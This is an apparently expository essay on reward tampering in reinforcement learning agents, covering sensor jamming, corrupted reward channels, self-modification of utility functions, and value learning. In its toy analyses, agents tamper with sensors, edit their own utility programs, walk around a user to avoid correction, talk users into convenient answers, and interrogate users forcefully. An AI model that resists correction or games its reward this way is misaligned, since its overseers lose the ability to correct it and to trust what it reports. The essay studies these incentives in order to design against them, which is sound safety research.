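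The agent goes wrong by treating a reward from a jammed sensor as genuine. Suppose it knew that the sensor would show 1 in this state whatever the truth. A reading of 1 would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule its beliefs would stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing would be worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent would prefer the neutral position. So if an agent knows that a state corrupts reward, it can ignore the rewards it gets there and judge the state by what it has learned elsewhere.

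Designers can rarely supply this knowledge, especially if the agent represents states in a neural network that nobody can interpret. Everitt and Hutter therefore use an indirect test. The agent predicts the reward in each state twice, once from its model of what the sensor will show and once from its beliefs about the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. After a loss with a jammed sensor, the sensor model assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but the beliefs about utility assign it only 1/3, so the test rules out the plan. A loss with a working sensor passes the test, but the agent avoids it because it is worth −1/3.

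The rule still allows the agent to learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Someone who opens the fridge while holding up a picture of milk knows in advance what they will see, so the sight is no evidence. When the agent takes only permitted actions, its value function reduces to

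V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s)

summed over states s and candidate utility functions u. B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief that u is the true utility function. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it.

This approach was tested in a toy model with five underlying situations, four settings of the reward sensor and ten candidate utility functions. A reward-maximiser always chose the sensor setting that showed the highest reward. The constrained agent derived its starting beliefs about utility from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most parameter settings of the model, the test then allowed it to choose only states with a sensor that had not been tampered with.

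The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports the true reward. The test also misses some tampering. In the chess example, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor jammed at 0 passes there. The agent has no motive to jam the sensor, but it might do so by accident. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) warns that in longer tasks there may sometimes be no policy that passes the test. If the agent can predict exactly what it will learn from its reward data, even learning without tampering looks like a planned change of belief.

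### Corruption that is already there

Removing the motive to tamper does not help an agent that comes across a fault it did not cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell from the signal whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is genuine. If the true rewards for good and bad states were swapped, and the corruption swapped them back, the robot would observe exactly the same rewards. An agent therefore cannot learn what it should do without some assumption about the corruption.

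Assumptions that look generous may still not prevent large losses. In one construction, at most two states are corrupt, most states are good, and the agent can move freely and stay anywhere. With 100 states that might be corrupt, a reward-maximiser and an agent that uses reward only as evidence about true reward can both lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. Each explores everything and settles in the state that looks best, which may be the worst. The second agent has the right goal and reasons correctly, but it cannot tell an excellent state from a corrupt one using its data.

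The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the state corrupts this feedback, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance from stories or from a supervisor's considered judgement. If at most q states corrupt the feedback received in them, an agent that receives reports about a state in more than 2q different states can determine its true reward by majority vote. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot. These guarantees cover faults in the agent's senses, but not a supervisor who is mistaken in the same way everywhere.

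### When the utility function does not fit the model

A designer who uses Hibbard's recipe has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function therefore starts as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find the part of its model that fits. If it finds no match, or several, Hibbard says the agent fails or keeps exploring in the hope of finding one. He accepts that the approach cannot work in an arbitrary environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. He adds that other designs also need prior knowledge. A reward signal, for example, is useful only if the rewards from the environment accurately reflect what the agent should be doing.

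The description may also match the wrong thing. A good model of the valve includes the camera, so it has one variable for the valve's condition and another for the camera's report. If "the valve is safe" matches the second variable, the agent will tape the lens even though its utility depends on the state of its model. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper formalizes this case with a utility function over states that assigns maximum utility to any state with a jammed sensor. They conclude that the utility function must depend only on the part of the state that excludes the sensor's condition. The danger is greater for an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. The hypothesis "utility is whatever the sensor shows" fits every possible reward, so the rewards can't refute it, and only a low prior probability limits its influence.

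Belief-based rewards raise a similar interpretation problem. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would swap the two states when applied to the second, and so encourage the opposite behaviour. Even with a single model, an agent could get undeserved reward by causing belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues answer that an agent with no reason to alter its model keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs, so the beliefs are interpretable in principle. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can interpret them in practice.

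Some features may never enter the agent's beliefs. If a valve has a hairline crack that never affects any reading, a model trained to predict readings does not improve its predictions by representing the crack, and a reward function computed from the belief state will not detect a crack that isn't represented there. A partial remedy is to give reward only once the history makes it clear that the task is done. The agent then has a reason to seek observations that show this, for example by ordering an X-ray of the valve, but this works only if such observations are available.

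In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard replies to the general worry about inaccurate models. He agrees that his agents need accurate ones, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for errors that soon show up in the results, but a weaker one for errors about the sensor itself, because an agent that does not know its lens is taped over will see nothing to correct its mistake.

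### Utility that no observation reveals

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* works out how far an agent can learn to pursue a goal it does not perceive. Someone who donates to a malaria charity usually never sees the person whose life the money saves. She can still pursue the goal of saving lives, because that person's survival makes a difference that somebody could observe. If two hidden states differ in reward but in nothing observable, the agent cannot distinguish them by any experiment, so it cannot learn what to do.

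The essay therefore defines states by what the agent would observe after each possible course of action, and attaches rewards to those states. It proves that for every reward function of this kind there is an experiment, certain to end, that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment may do harm, so an agent that values the state of the world will sometimes choose not to observe it. In the essay's example, a machine rewarded for making paperclips operates levers outside a closed box to shape the metal inside. Opening the shutter shows how the work is going but also ruins it. The machine should open the shutter occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep it closed.

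This solution does not easily cover what happens after the agent is destroyed. A robot bodyguard might do best to step in front of a bullet if that gives its client time to escape. But the robot cannot distinguish between the outcomes in which it is destroyed, so a reward defined by observable consequences has to value them equally, whether or not the client survives. According to the essay, rewards on arbitrary hidden states would allow the distinction but would remove any guarantee that the agent can learn.

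Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, encounter a related difficulty in extending AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories, and they count Hibbard's proposal among the earlier suggestions that their framework covers. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. If this represents the agent's death, the designer must assign a value to the truncated history. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the time after the end has zero value, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. For the bodyguard, zero would be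 the wrong value whenever its client was likely to escape. Hibbard's average over hidden states could give a better one, provided that the robot's model of the world continued past its last observation.

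## Choosing which utility function judges a change to the evaluator

An agent with a model-based utility function has no reason to tape a picture over its lens, but it may still be able to rewrite the program that computes its utility. Suppose the camera breaks and the valve agent has to decide without a reading. Opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so leaving it shut, with a utility of 0, is better. If the agent first edits the program to assign 0 instead of −50 to opening a faulty valve, the expected utility of opening becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 under the edited program but is still −2 under the original.

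This problem is separate from the choice between scoring observations and scoring the world. An agent can get one right and the other wrong, as the valve agent shows when it is able both to tape the lens and to edit the program:

| | Judges plans by the function it will have later | Judges plans by the function it has now |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends on the camera's report | Edits the program or tapes the lens | Tapes the lens but leaves the program alone |
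| Utility depends on the valve's condition | Edits the program | Does neither |

### Running plans through the box

Demski and Garrabrant imagine designers who build a reward button into an agent as a sealed box. The box might be able to work out what rewards people would want to give, and it might punish any attempt to alter the box. An agent whose goal is to get a high output from the box will still look for a way to take control of it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

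The designers can instead have the agent predict the outcome of each plan, run the predictions through the same box, and pick the plan with the highest score. The current box then scores any plan to alter the box, and high scores that the altered box would produce later do not count. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such an agent an observation-utility maximiser.

The name is a little misleading, because such an agent's utility function, like a history-based reward, can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. It can then withhold points for a "safe" report that arrives after the agent has taped the lens. But the design doesn't require this. If the designers write a function that gives a point for every "safe" report, the agent will protect that function and tape the lens.

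A utility function that depends on the world can still leave the agent something to tamper with. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent tries to give people what they want, and there is a drug that makes people want only the drug. The agent could have a reason to hand it out, since drugged people are easy to satisfy. The drug leaves the agent's utility function the same but changes the preferences it refers to. Judging actions by the current function protects only the function itself, so Demski and Garrabrant look for "stable pointers" to value, which are ways of referring to someone's values that do not encourage the agent to alter them.

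### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out what an agent does if it can rewrite its utility function at any time. Each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent values an action at time t by adding up the utilities it expects at each later step k, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Writing h_k for the history up to step k, the paper defines three versions of this sum:

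- The hedonistic value function is the expectation of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · u_{k+1}(h_k). It scores each step by the utility function that the agent will have chosen by then.
- The ignorant value function is the expectation of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · u_t(h_k). It scores every step by the present utility function and predicts the future as if the agent's present policy would choose all its later actions.
- The realistic value function has the same sum as the ignorant one, but it predicts the future from the policies the agent will really follow after any rewrite.

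The broken camera gives a different result for each of them. Without an edit, the agent leaves the valve shut and gets 0.

| Value function | Function that scores the outcome | What the agent expects to do after the edit | Value of editing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The edited one | Open the valve | 8 | Edits |
| Ignorant | The current one | Leave the valve shut | 0 | Is indifferent |
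| Realistic | The current one | Open the valve | −2 | Refuses |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it submit, in place of a move, a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent submits the command. Its value is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the maximum for any history, and the quality of its chess no longer matters. The problem remains even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues leave open whether the changed agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score or would not mind being switched off.

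The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its utility function, because two plans that differ only in whether they change it have the same value. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer. "Ignorant" describes how the agent calculates value. An agent could have an accurate model of its own code and still use a value function that leaves out the effects of rewriting it.

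For the realistic agent, the paper proves that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. If a new policy would act badly after an observation that might occur, adopting it would have a lower expected value, by the current utility function, than keeping the current policy, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designers do not have to penalize rewriting.

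The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, which a real agent would have to learn. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to its input. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out, their chess agent might leave its utility function alone and reprogram the chessboard to give it a high reward for a lost game.

People can reason in the realistic way too. Hibbard explains that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that the drug would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him, which is bad by his current values. The hedonistic value function would instead count the satisfaction of the addict he would become.

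### Fixing the objective

The realistic agent's way of scoring the future is called current-utility evaluation. According to Everitt and colleagues in the reward-tampering paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to need it, in a 2007 design called the Gödel machine. This machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Without some restriction, the easiest improvement to prove might be a reward function that gives higher rewards. Schmidhuber solved this by having the machine evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

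Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Hibbard formalised one version of this argument in 2012 by proving that some optimal policy never modifies the agent. This result also holds for ignorant agents, which don't account for the effects of changing themselves, but those agents have other optimal policies that modify them at random. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved the stronger result that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies are essentially non-modifying. They conclude that Omohundro's argument works only if an agent can predict the effects of changing itself and judges those effects by its current utility function.

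The change can be written as a change of one subscript. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and let θ_t be the setting of the reward function at that time, so that the agent's reward is R(S_t; θ_t). At time k, an ordinary reward-maximiser tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), summed from t = k + 1 to the final step m.

Under current-utility evaluation, the agent instead maximises the expected value of

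Σ R(S_t; θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The setting θ_k is already in place when the agent acts at time k, so nothing the agent does can alter it. Later settings can still influence the agent's actions, but they no longer affect how it currently scores the results.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed in this way. A reply on LessWrong suggests that AI systems may well have preferences of the form E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], the sum with the fixed subscript, where the values held at the starting time t0 score the states at every later time. When such an agent agrees to change its preferences, it still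 holds them, so it is choosing an option that is worse by its own current values. The reply seems right about agents of this kind. But maximising utility does not require that objective, and the hedonistic and ignorant agents maximise their own value functions without preserving their goals.

### A user who can correct the agent

Under current-utility evaluation, the objective is fixed within each decision but can change between decisions. If θ changes between Monday and Tuesday, the agent may spend Tuesday undoing Monday's work. This is called time inconsistency, meaning that the agent would later choose against its present plan. Everitt and colleagues compare a planner that accounts for later changes to its goal with one that ignores them. They test both on another version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, in which the agent can tamper with its reward function instead of its view.

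The reward at each step is

R_t = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The grid has a switch tile for each θ, and standing on the tile flips it. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts with the wrong settings, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the settings change to the intended ones. The user is on the direct route to the objects, though the agent can walk around.

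An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it gets a reward of 2, whereas it would get 0 under either the initial or the intended settings.

The planner that takes its change of goal into account behaves like the realistic agent. It predicts that if it met the user, it would later collect diamonds and push rocks away, which is bad by its present utility function. It judges both correction by the user and tampering with the switches by that function, so it walks around the user, stays off the switches and collects rocks.

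The planner that ignores the change of goal chooses each action as if it would also use its current utility function to choose all its later actions. It therefore sees no gain in flipping a switch or avoiding the user, and takes the direct route. The user corrects it on the way, and from then on it collects diamonds, as intended. This success depends partly on where the user is standing, because the agent would not go out of its way to be corrected.

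The second planner's calculation is much the same as the ignorant agent's. The 2016 paper treated this indifference as a defect because it left the agent liable to damage itself. The reward-tampering paper follows work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt, and treats the indifference as a feature that a designer might choose. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Research they cite suggests that Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow it, may naturally ignore changes of goal. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for them.

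### What the guarantees assume

The results for both planners require certain arrows to be missing from the causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues state these conditions as three assumptions.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It isn't private if other people or programs can read it. For example, a trading partner might cooperate only with agents whose code gives some weight to the partner's interests. The agent would then have a reason to rewrite its code that is unrelated to getting a better score.

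The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. If the user reacts to a strange setting in a way that reveals something useful, such as where more rocks are hidden, a planner that takes changes of goal into account might alter the setting just to see the reaction. A planner that ignores such changes does not need this assumption, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at the new settings.

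Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward for a step may depend on the state of the world at that step but not on the reward function's setting at that step. This condition fails if the function gives reward for its own settings. For example, someone who wishes she enjoyed opera has a reason to change her tastes even when she judges the change by her current preferences.

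If all three assumptions hold, the planner that accounts for its later goals has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. If the reward function is private and state-based, the planner that ignores its later goals has no reason to influence it at all. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only partly and recommend judging case by case how much this matters.

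### Learning a goal without choosing it

An agent that takes future corrections into account resists them, but if it ignores them, it can't prepare for them. Agents that are supposed to learn what to value have the same problem. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, if learning works by replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

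*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay about Dewey's agents, illustrates this with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which before delivering. Say a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.05. If the drone's present utility function is an even mixture of "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the workplace", delivering to either place scores 0.5, whether or not the drone knows where the customer is. Finding out first then scores only 0.45, so the drone delivers without checking. If it judges the plan by the utility function it will have after learning the location, finding out first scores 0.95.

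The drone's present function was badly written, so this only looks like a case for judging by tomorrow's function. The customer wants a sandwich wherever she is. A function that gives 1 if a sandwich reaches her never has to change, because the drone's uncertainty about where she is belongs in its beliefs. By this function, first finding out where she is is worth 0.95, and guessing is worth 0.5.

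The value learners that Dewey proposes apply this to uncertainty about the goal itself. The designers supply a rule P(U|h), which states how likely each candidate utility function U is to be the right one given a history h. The agent then values an action a as

V(a) = Σ P(h|a) · Σ P(U|h) · U(h)

where the outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner sum over candidate functions. The agent seems to change its values as it learns. But the inner sum depends only on h, and so, as the essay points out, it amounts to one utility function over histories that stays the same throughout.

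The agent's behavior then depends on its rule for learning what to value. Suppose it thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be what it should collect, and it believes whatever the user says. If it asks an honest user, its probability for diamonds will go to 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average of its possible later beliefs is still 0.5. If it can talk the user into saying "rocks" because rocks are easier to collect, it knows in advance that its probability for diamonds will fall to 0. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents with an incentive to steer their own learning in this way, sets out conditions under which the problem arises, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The sandwich essay suggests testing any design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

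A learning process is uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build one.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise an intended reward function θ* that it does not know. What the user says or does is evidence about θ* but cannot change it. Under assumptions like the three above, the agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid with the switches, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible, which is the opposite of what the realistic planner does.

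The weak point is the agent's theory of how the user's behaviour relates to θ*. The agent never observes θ* or the true rewards, so it can't learn this theory from its data, and the designers have to supply it. Designers often assume that the user pursues the goal more or less rationally. That assumption can fail for evidence the agent has corrupted, and an agent with a mistaken theory may dismiss a correction it should accept.

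The other method uses a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, and the agent predicts what reward function it would have been given if it had followed that policy. It then maximises this function in the real world. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the switches to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds whatever the real switches show. Flipping the real switches would not change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

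This approach needs no theory of how the user's behaviour relates to θ*, but the agent must be able to learn how the user makes corrections, and the user must behave the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case, for instance when the user noticed the problem only because of something the agent had just done.

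Both methods let an agent prepare for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects. But both also give it a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. Uninfluenceability does not rule this out, because it stops the agent from steering what it learns but not from learning it faster. In the grid, the candidate functions count only rocks and diamonds. If knowing the right one is worth 100 points to the agent, it will accept any amount of distress to the user to find out, because neither function deducts points for distress. The agent will hold back only if the functions it considers likely already give weight to how it treats people.

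As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that someone will change that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

### Refining one's own values

A direct learner gets its evidence from someone else, but people also change their minds about what they want by thinking it over. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that changing one's mind this way can have positive expected utility.

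They model reflection as dividing an option into more specific ones. Suppose someone has a free Saturday and values "go into town" at 6, more than anything else she could do. If she thinks about it, she will see that this could mean the museum or the market. She expects one to be worth 9 and the other 3, but she doesn't know which. If she goes without thinking, she is equally likely to end up at either, so her expected value is 6. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 9.

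In general, reflection divides an option A into two versions, which turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that she would end up with the first version if she simply chose A. London and Mohseni assume a reflection principle:

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

So the value she gives A now equals the value she expects to give it after thinking. If she expected to value it more highly later, she should value it more highly already. They also assume that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. The better version is worth at least as much as any average of the two, and more whenever they differ, so the expected value of choosing after reflection is strictly higher than U(A).

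The theorem assumes that reflection itself never reduces utility. If each round instead reduces utility by a fixed amount, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the loss. With gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a loss of 0.5 per round, the agent should reflect for two rounds and then act, for a net gain of 3. London and Mohseni sum up their view of rational choice as "refine, then maximize". They also show that reflection sometimes removes a conflict between values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than anything she had considered, so she does not have to weigh one value against the other.

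The person makes her final choice with values she did not have when she began, but this need not conflict with current-utility evaluation, because the reflection principle ties her new values to her old ones. The principle requires the present value of a position to equal its expected later value, which excludes the chess agent's command, for example. If the agent's position is worth 0.5 by its present function and the agent knows that the edited function will give 1, the two values differ.

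The principle still allows some arbitrary changes. Suppose the woman tosses a coin and makes herself love the museum if it lands heads and the market if it lands tails. Before the toss, she expects to value one at 9 and the other at 3, so her average is still 6 and the formula gives the same gain of 3. But by her values before the toss, the museum and the market were worth the same, and nothing has improved. London and Mohseni say that their theory is about making existing commitments more precise, not transforming preferences. That restriction rules out the coin, but it is not part of the equations. To apply the theorem, an agent must already know that its reflection will reveal what it cares about.

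### When the current function should have the last word

Suppose a technician mistypes the valve agent's penalty as −5 instead of −50. Under the mistaken function, opening the valve without a reading is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The technician notices and offers to correct the number. A realistic agent predicts that after the correction it would leave the valve shut, which its current function values at 0. It therefore counts the correction as a loss of 7 and will try to avoid it. The same reasoning kept it from changing −50 to 0, so the agent protects its current function whether or not that function is right. The proof that realistic agents perform well doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the original function captures what the designers want.

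A direct learner can treat the two cases differently. If it assigns equal probability to −5 and −50 as the intended penalty, opening the valve is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.5. If it first gets the right number from a reliable technician, it can open the valve when the penalty is −5 and leave it shut when the penalty is −50, which is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. It should accept the correction even if getting it loses up to 1 point. Typing 0 into its own program would give it no information about the intended penalty, so it has no reason to do that.

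An agent that is too sure of its initial estimate loses this openness to correction. If it starts with 99% confidence in −5 and believes that the technician reports the right number 90% of the time, it gives −50 a probability of only about 8% after the technician reports that number. It still values opening the valve at 6.25, so it opens it. Calling a utility function provisional therefore keeps the agent open to correction only if the agent also considers it reasonably likely that the function is wrong.

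The current utility function is also a poor judge when part of it is only a shortcut. *Value learners & wireheading* considers agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead to limit computation. An agent that looks ten steps ahead now will want its next self to look nine steps ahead, and the one after that eight, so that every later choice serves the same ten steps. In the discussion under the essay, a hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due just after that. He then realises that in two years he will worry about the repayment, so he looks for a way to stop his future self from caring. The three-year limit may have been only a convenience, but because he judges the change by his current utility function, he protects the limit as if it were one of his values.

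Judging a change by the agent's current utility function is safest when the change gives no evidence about what the function was meant to achieve, as with a drug, a bug in a text interface or a knock to the computer. Corrections from a user and the results of careful reflection do give such evidence. An agent can accept them and still judge by its current function if that function refers to the intended goal without specifying its details. If the designers can't write such a function, they must choose between an agent that protects its current goal and one that lets other people change it.

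## Calculating what a change to a sensor is worth

An agent that scores the valve's actual condition, and judges every future by its present utility function, can put a price on each way of treating the lens. It considers each report the camera might give, finds the best decision after that report, and averages the results. For an action a that changes the observation channel but not the state, the expected utility is

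V(a) = −cost(a) + Σ_o max_d Σ_s P(s) · O(o|s,a) · u(s,d)

Here cost(a) is the utility the agent loses by doing a, for example in time and cleaning fluid. P(s) is the probability it currently assigns to state s, d is the decision it will make after seeing the report, and u(s,d) is the utility of that decision in that state. The sum over s is the amount decision d contributes to expected utility from cases where report o arrives. The agent takes the largest contribution for each report and adds these up.

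With the ordinary camera, opening the valve after a "safe" report contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 6.2. Opening it after a "faulty" report would contribute 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = −8.2, so the agent leaves it shut and gets 0. The total is 6.2. The other options work the same way:

| Information | After a "safe" report | After a "faulty" report | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
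| No camera | (no report) | (no report) | 0, by leaving the valve shut |
| Ordinary camera | Open, 6.2 | Leave shut, 0 | 6.2 |
| Clean lens | Open, 8 | Leave shut, 0 | 8 |
| Taped picture | Leave shut, 0 | (never happens) | 0 |

Cleaning the lens is therefore worth up to 1.8, and the agent should do it if it gives up less than that to do so. Taping the picture over the lens loses 6.2, the whole value of the camera.

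### Actions that also change the valve

Some actions on a sensor affect the state as well. The agent then has to replace P(s) with the probabilities that will hold after the action, which it gets from the transition function:

V(a) = −cost(a) + Σ_o max_d Σ_s′ [Σ_s T(s′|s,a) · P(s)] · O(o|s′,a) · u(s′,d)

Suppose the cleaning fluid drips onto the valve and, if the valve is safe, ruins it with probability x. The clean camera will show the damage, so the agent won't open a ruined valve, and cleaning is worth 8(1 − x). This is more than the 6.2 from leaving the lens alone if x is below 0.225.

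In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a more extreme case from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The test was perfectly informative, but it used up the match.

A change of state can also make up for lost information. For example, a sealant might repair a faulty valve 95% of the time but coat the lens, making the camera useless. The valve would then be safe with probability 0.99, and opening it without the camera would be worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, more than having a clean lens and no repair.

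In a longer task, u(s,d) has to include the expected value of everything that follows, and the state has to include the condition of the lens. If the lens would stay clean for 100 separate decisions like this one, cleaning it is worthwhile at any cost below 180.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

None of the options in the table is worth less than having no camera. Under some assumptions, the same is true of any free observation. The proof uses g(o,d) = Σ_s P(s) · O(o|s) · u(s,d), the contribution of decision d when report o arrives.

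1. Without the observation, the agent picks one decision for all cases and gets max_d Σ_o g(o,d). The sum over o has no effect on the utilities, because the probabilities of the possible reports add up to 1 in each state.
2. With the observation, the agent can pick a different decision for each report and gets Σ_o max_d g(o,d).
3. For any fixed decision d and any report o, the best contribution after o is at least g(o,d). Adding over all reports gives Σ_o max_d′ g(o,d′) ≥ Σ_o g(o,d).
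4. This is true of every d, including the one that is best without the observation, so the amount in step 2 is at least the amount in step 1.

An agent that looks before deciding can always ignore what it sees, and it gains if some report would lead it to a better decision. Looking adds no expected value only if a single decision is best after every possible report.

I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 in response to a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's. A bettor can estimate a horse's probability of winning from who its jockey is, or from everything she knows. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, as some philosophers held, both estimates are correct, and Ayer asked why she should bet on the second. Good replied that she expects to do at least as well by using more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea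 back to a closely related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it.

Ramsey's version can be applied geometrically to the valve. If p is the agent's probability that the valve is safe, opening it is worth 60p − 50 and leaving it shut is worth 0. A graph of the better option's value is flat up to p = 5/6 and then rises, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. The ordinary camera moves the agent's belief from 0.8 to either 0.973 or 0.308, and the probability-weighted average stays at 0.8. The best decision is still worth 0 at 0.308, but it is worth about 8.4 at 0.973. The belief has a 0.74 chance of rising to 0.973, so the expected value with the camera is again about 6.2.

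The proof depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms spells out:

- The observation is free, so making it does not itself lower utility.
- Making it changes neither the state nor the decisions available afterwards. Costello's test fails this condition.
- The agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states, which is act-state independence.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best decision by those beliefs.

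London and Mohseni also require the prior probabilities to be proper and countably additive, meaning they total 1 and still add up correctly over an infinite list of possibilities. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions.

The agent need not be able to state what it learned. A blurred image may raise its confidence that the valve is safe without making any particular statement certain. Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts its later beliefs. For example, its current confidence that the valve is safe, given that it will end up 90% confident of this, must be 90%. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for sequential tasks, showing that an agent that uses more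 of its history to choose its next action cannot expect to do worse than one that uses only part of that history.

### Comparing sensors without knowing their use

The value of 1.8 for cleaning the lens depends on the 0.8 chance that the valve is safe and on the utilities of +10 and −50. An engineer who installs a camera may not know any of these numbers. The statistician David Blackwell found a comparison that doesn't require them, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

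It rests on the idea of garbling. A channel O₂ is a garbling of a channel O₁ if someone who sees only the reports from O₁ could produce the reports of O₂ by adding noise or dropping detail:

O₂(o₂|s) = Σ K(o₂|o₁) · O₁(o₁|s), summed over o₁

K(o₂|o₁) is the probability of turning report o₁ into report o₂, and it must not depend on the state. Reversing one in ten of the clean camera's reports at random gives the ordinary camera, and replacing every report with "safe" gives the taped camera.

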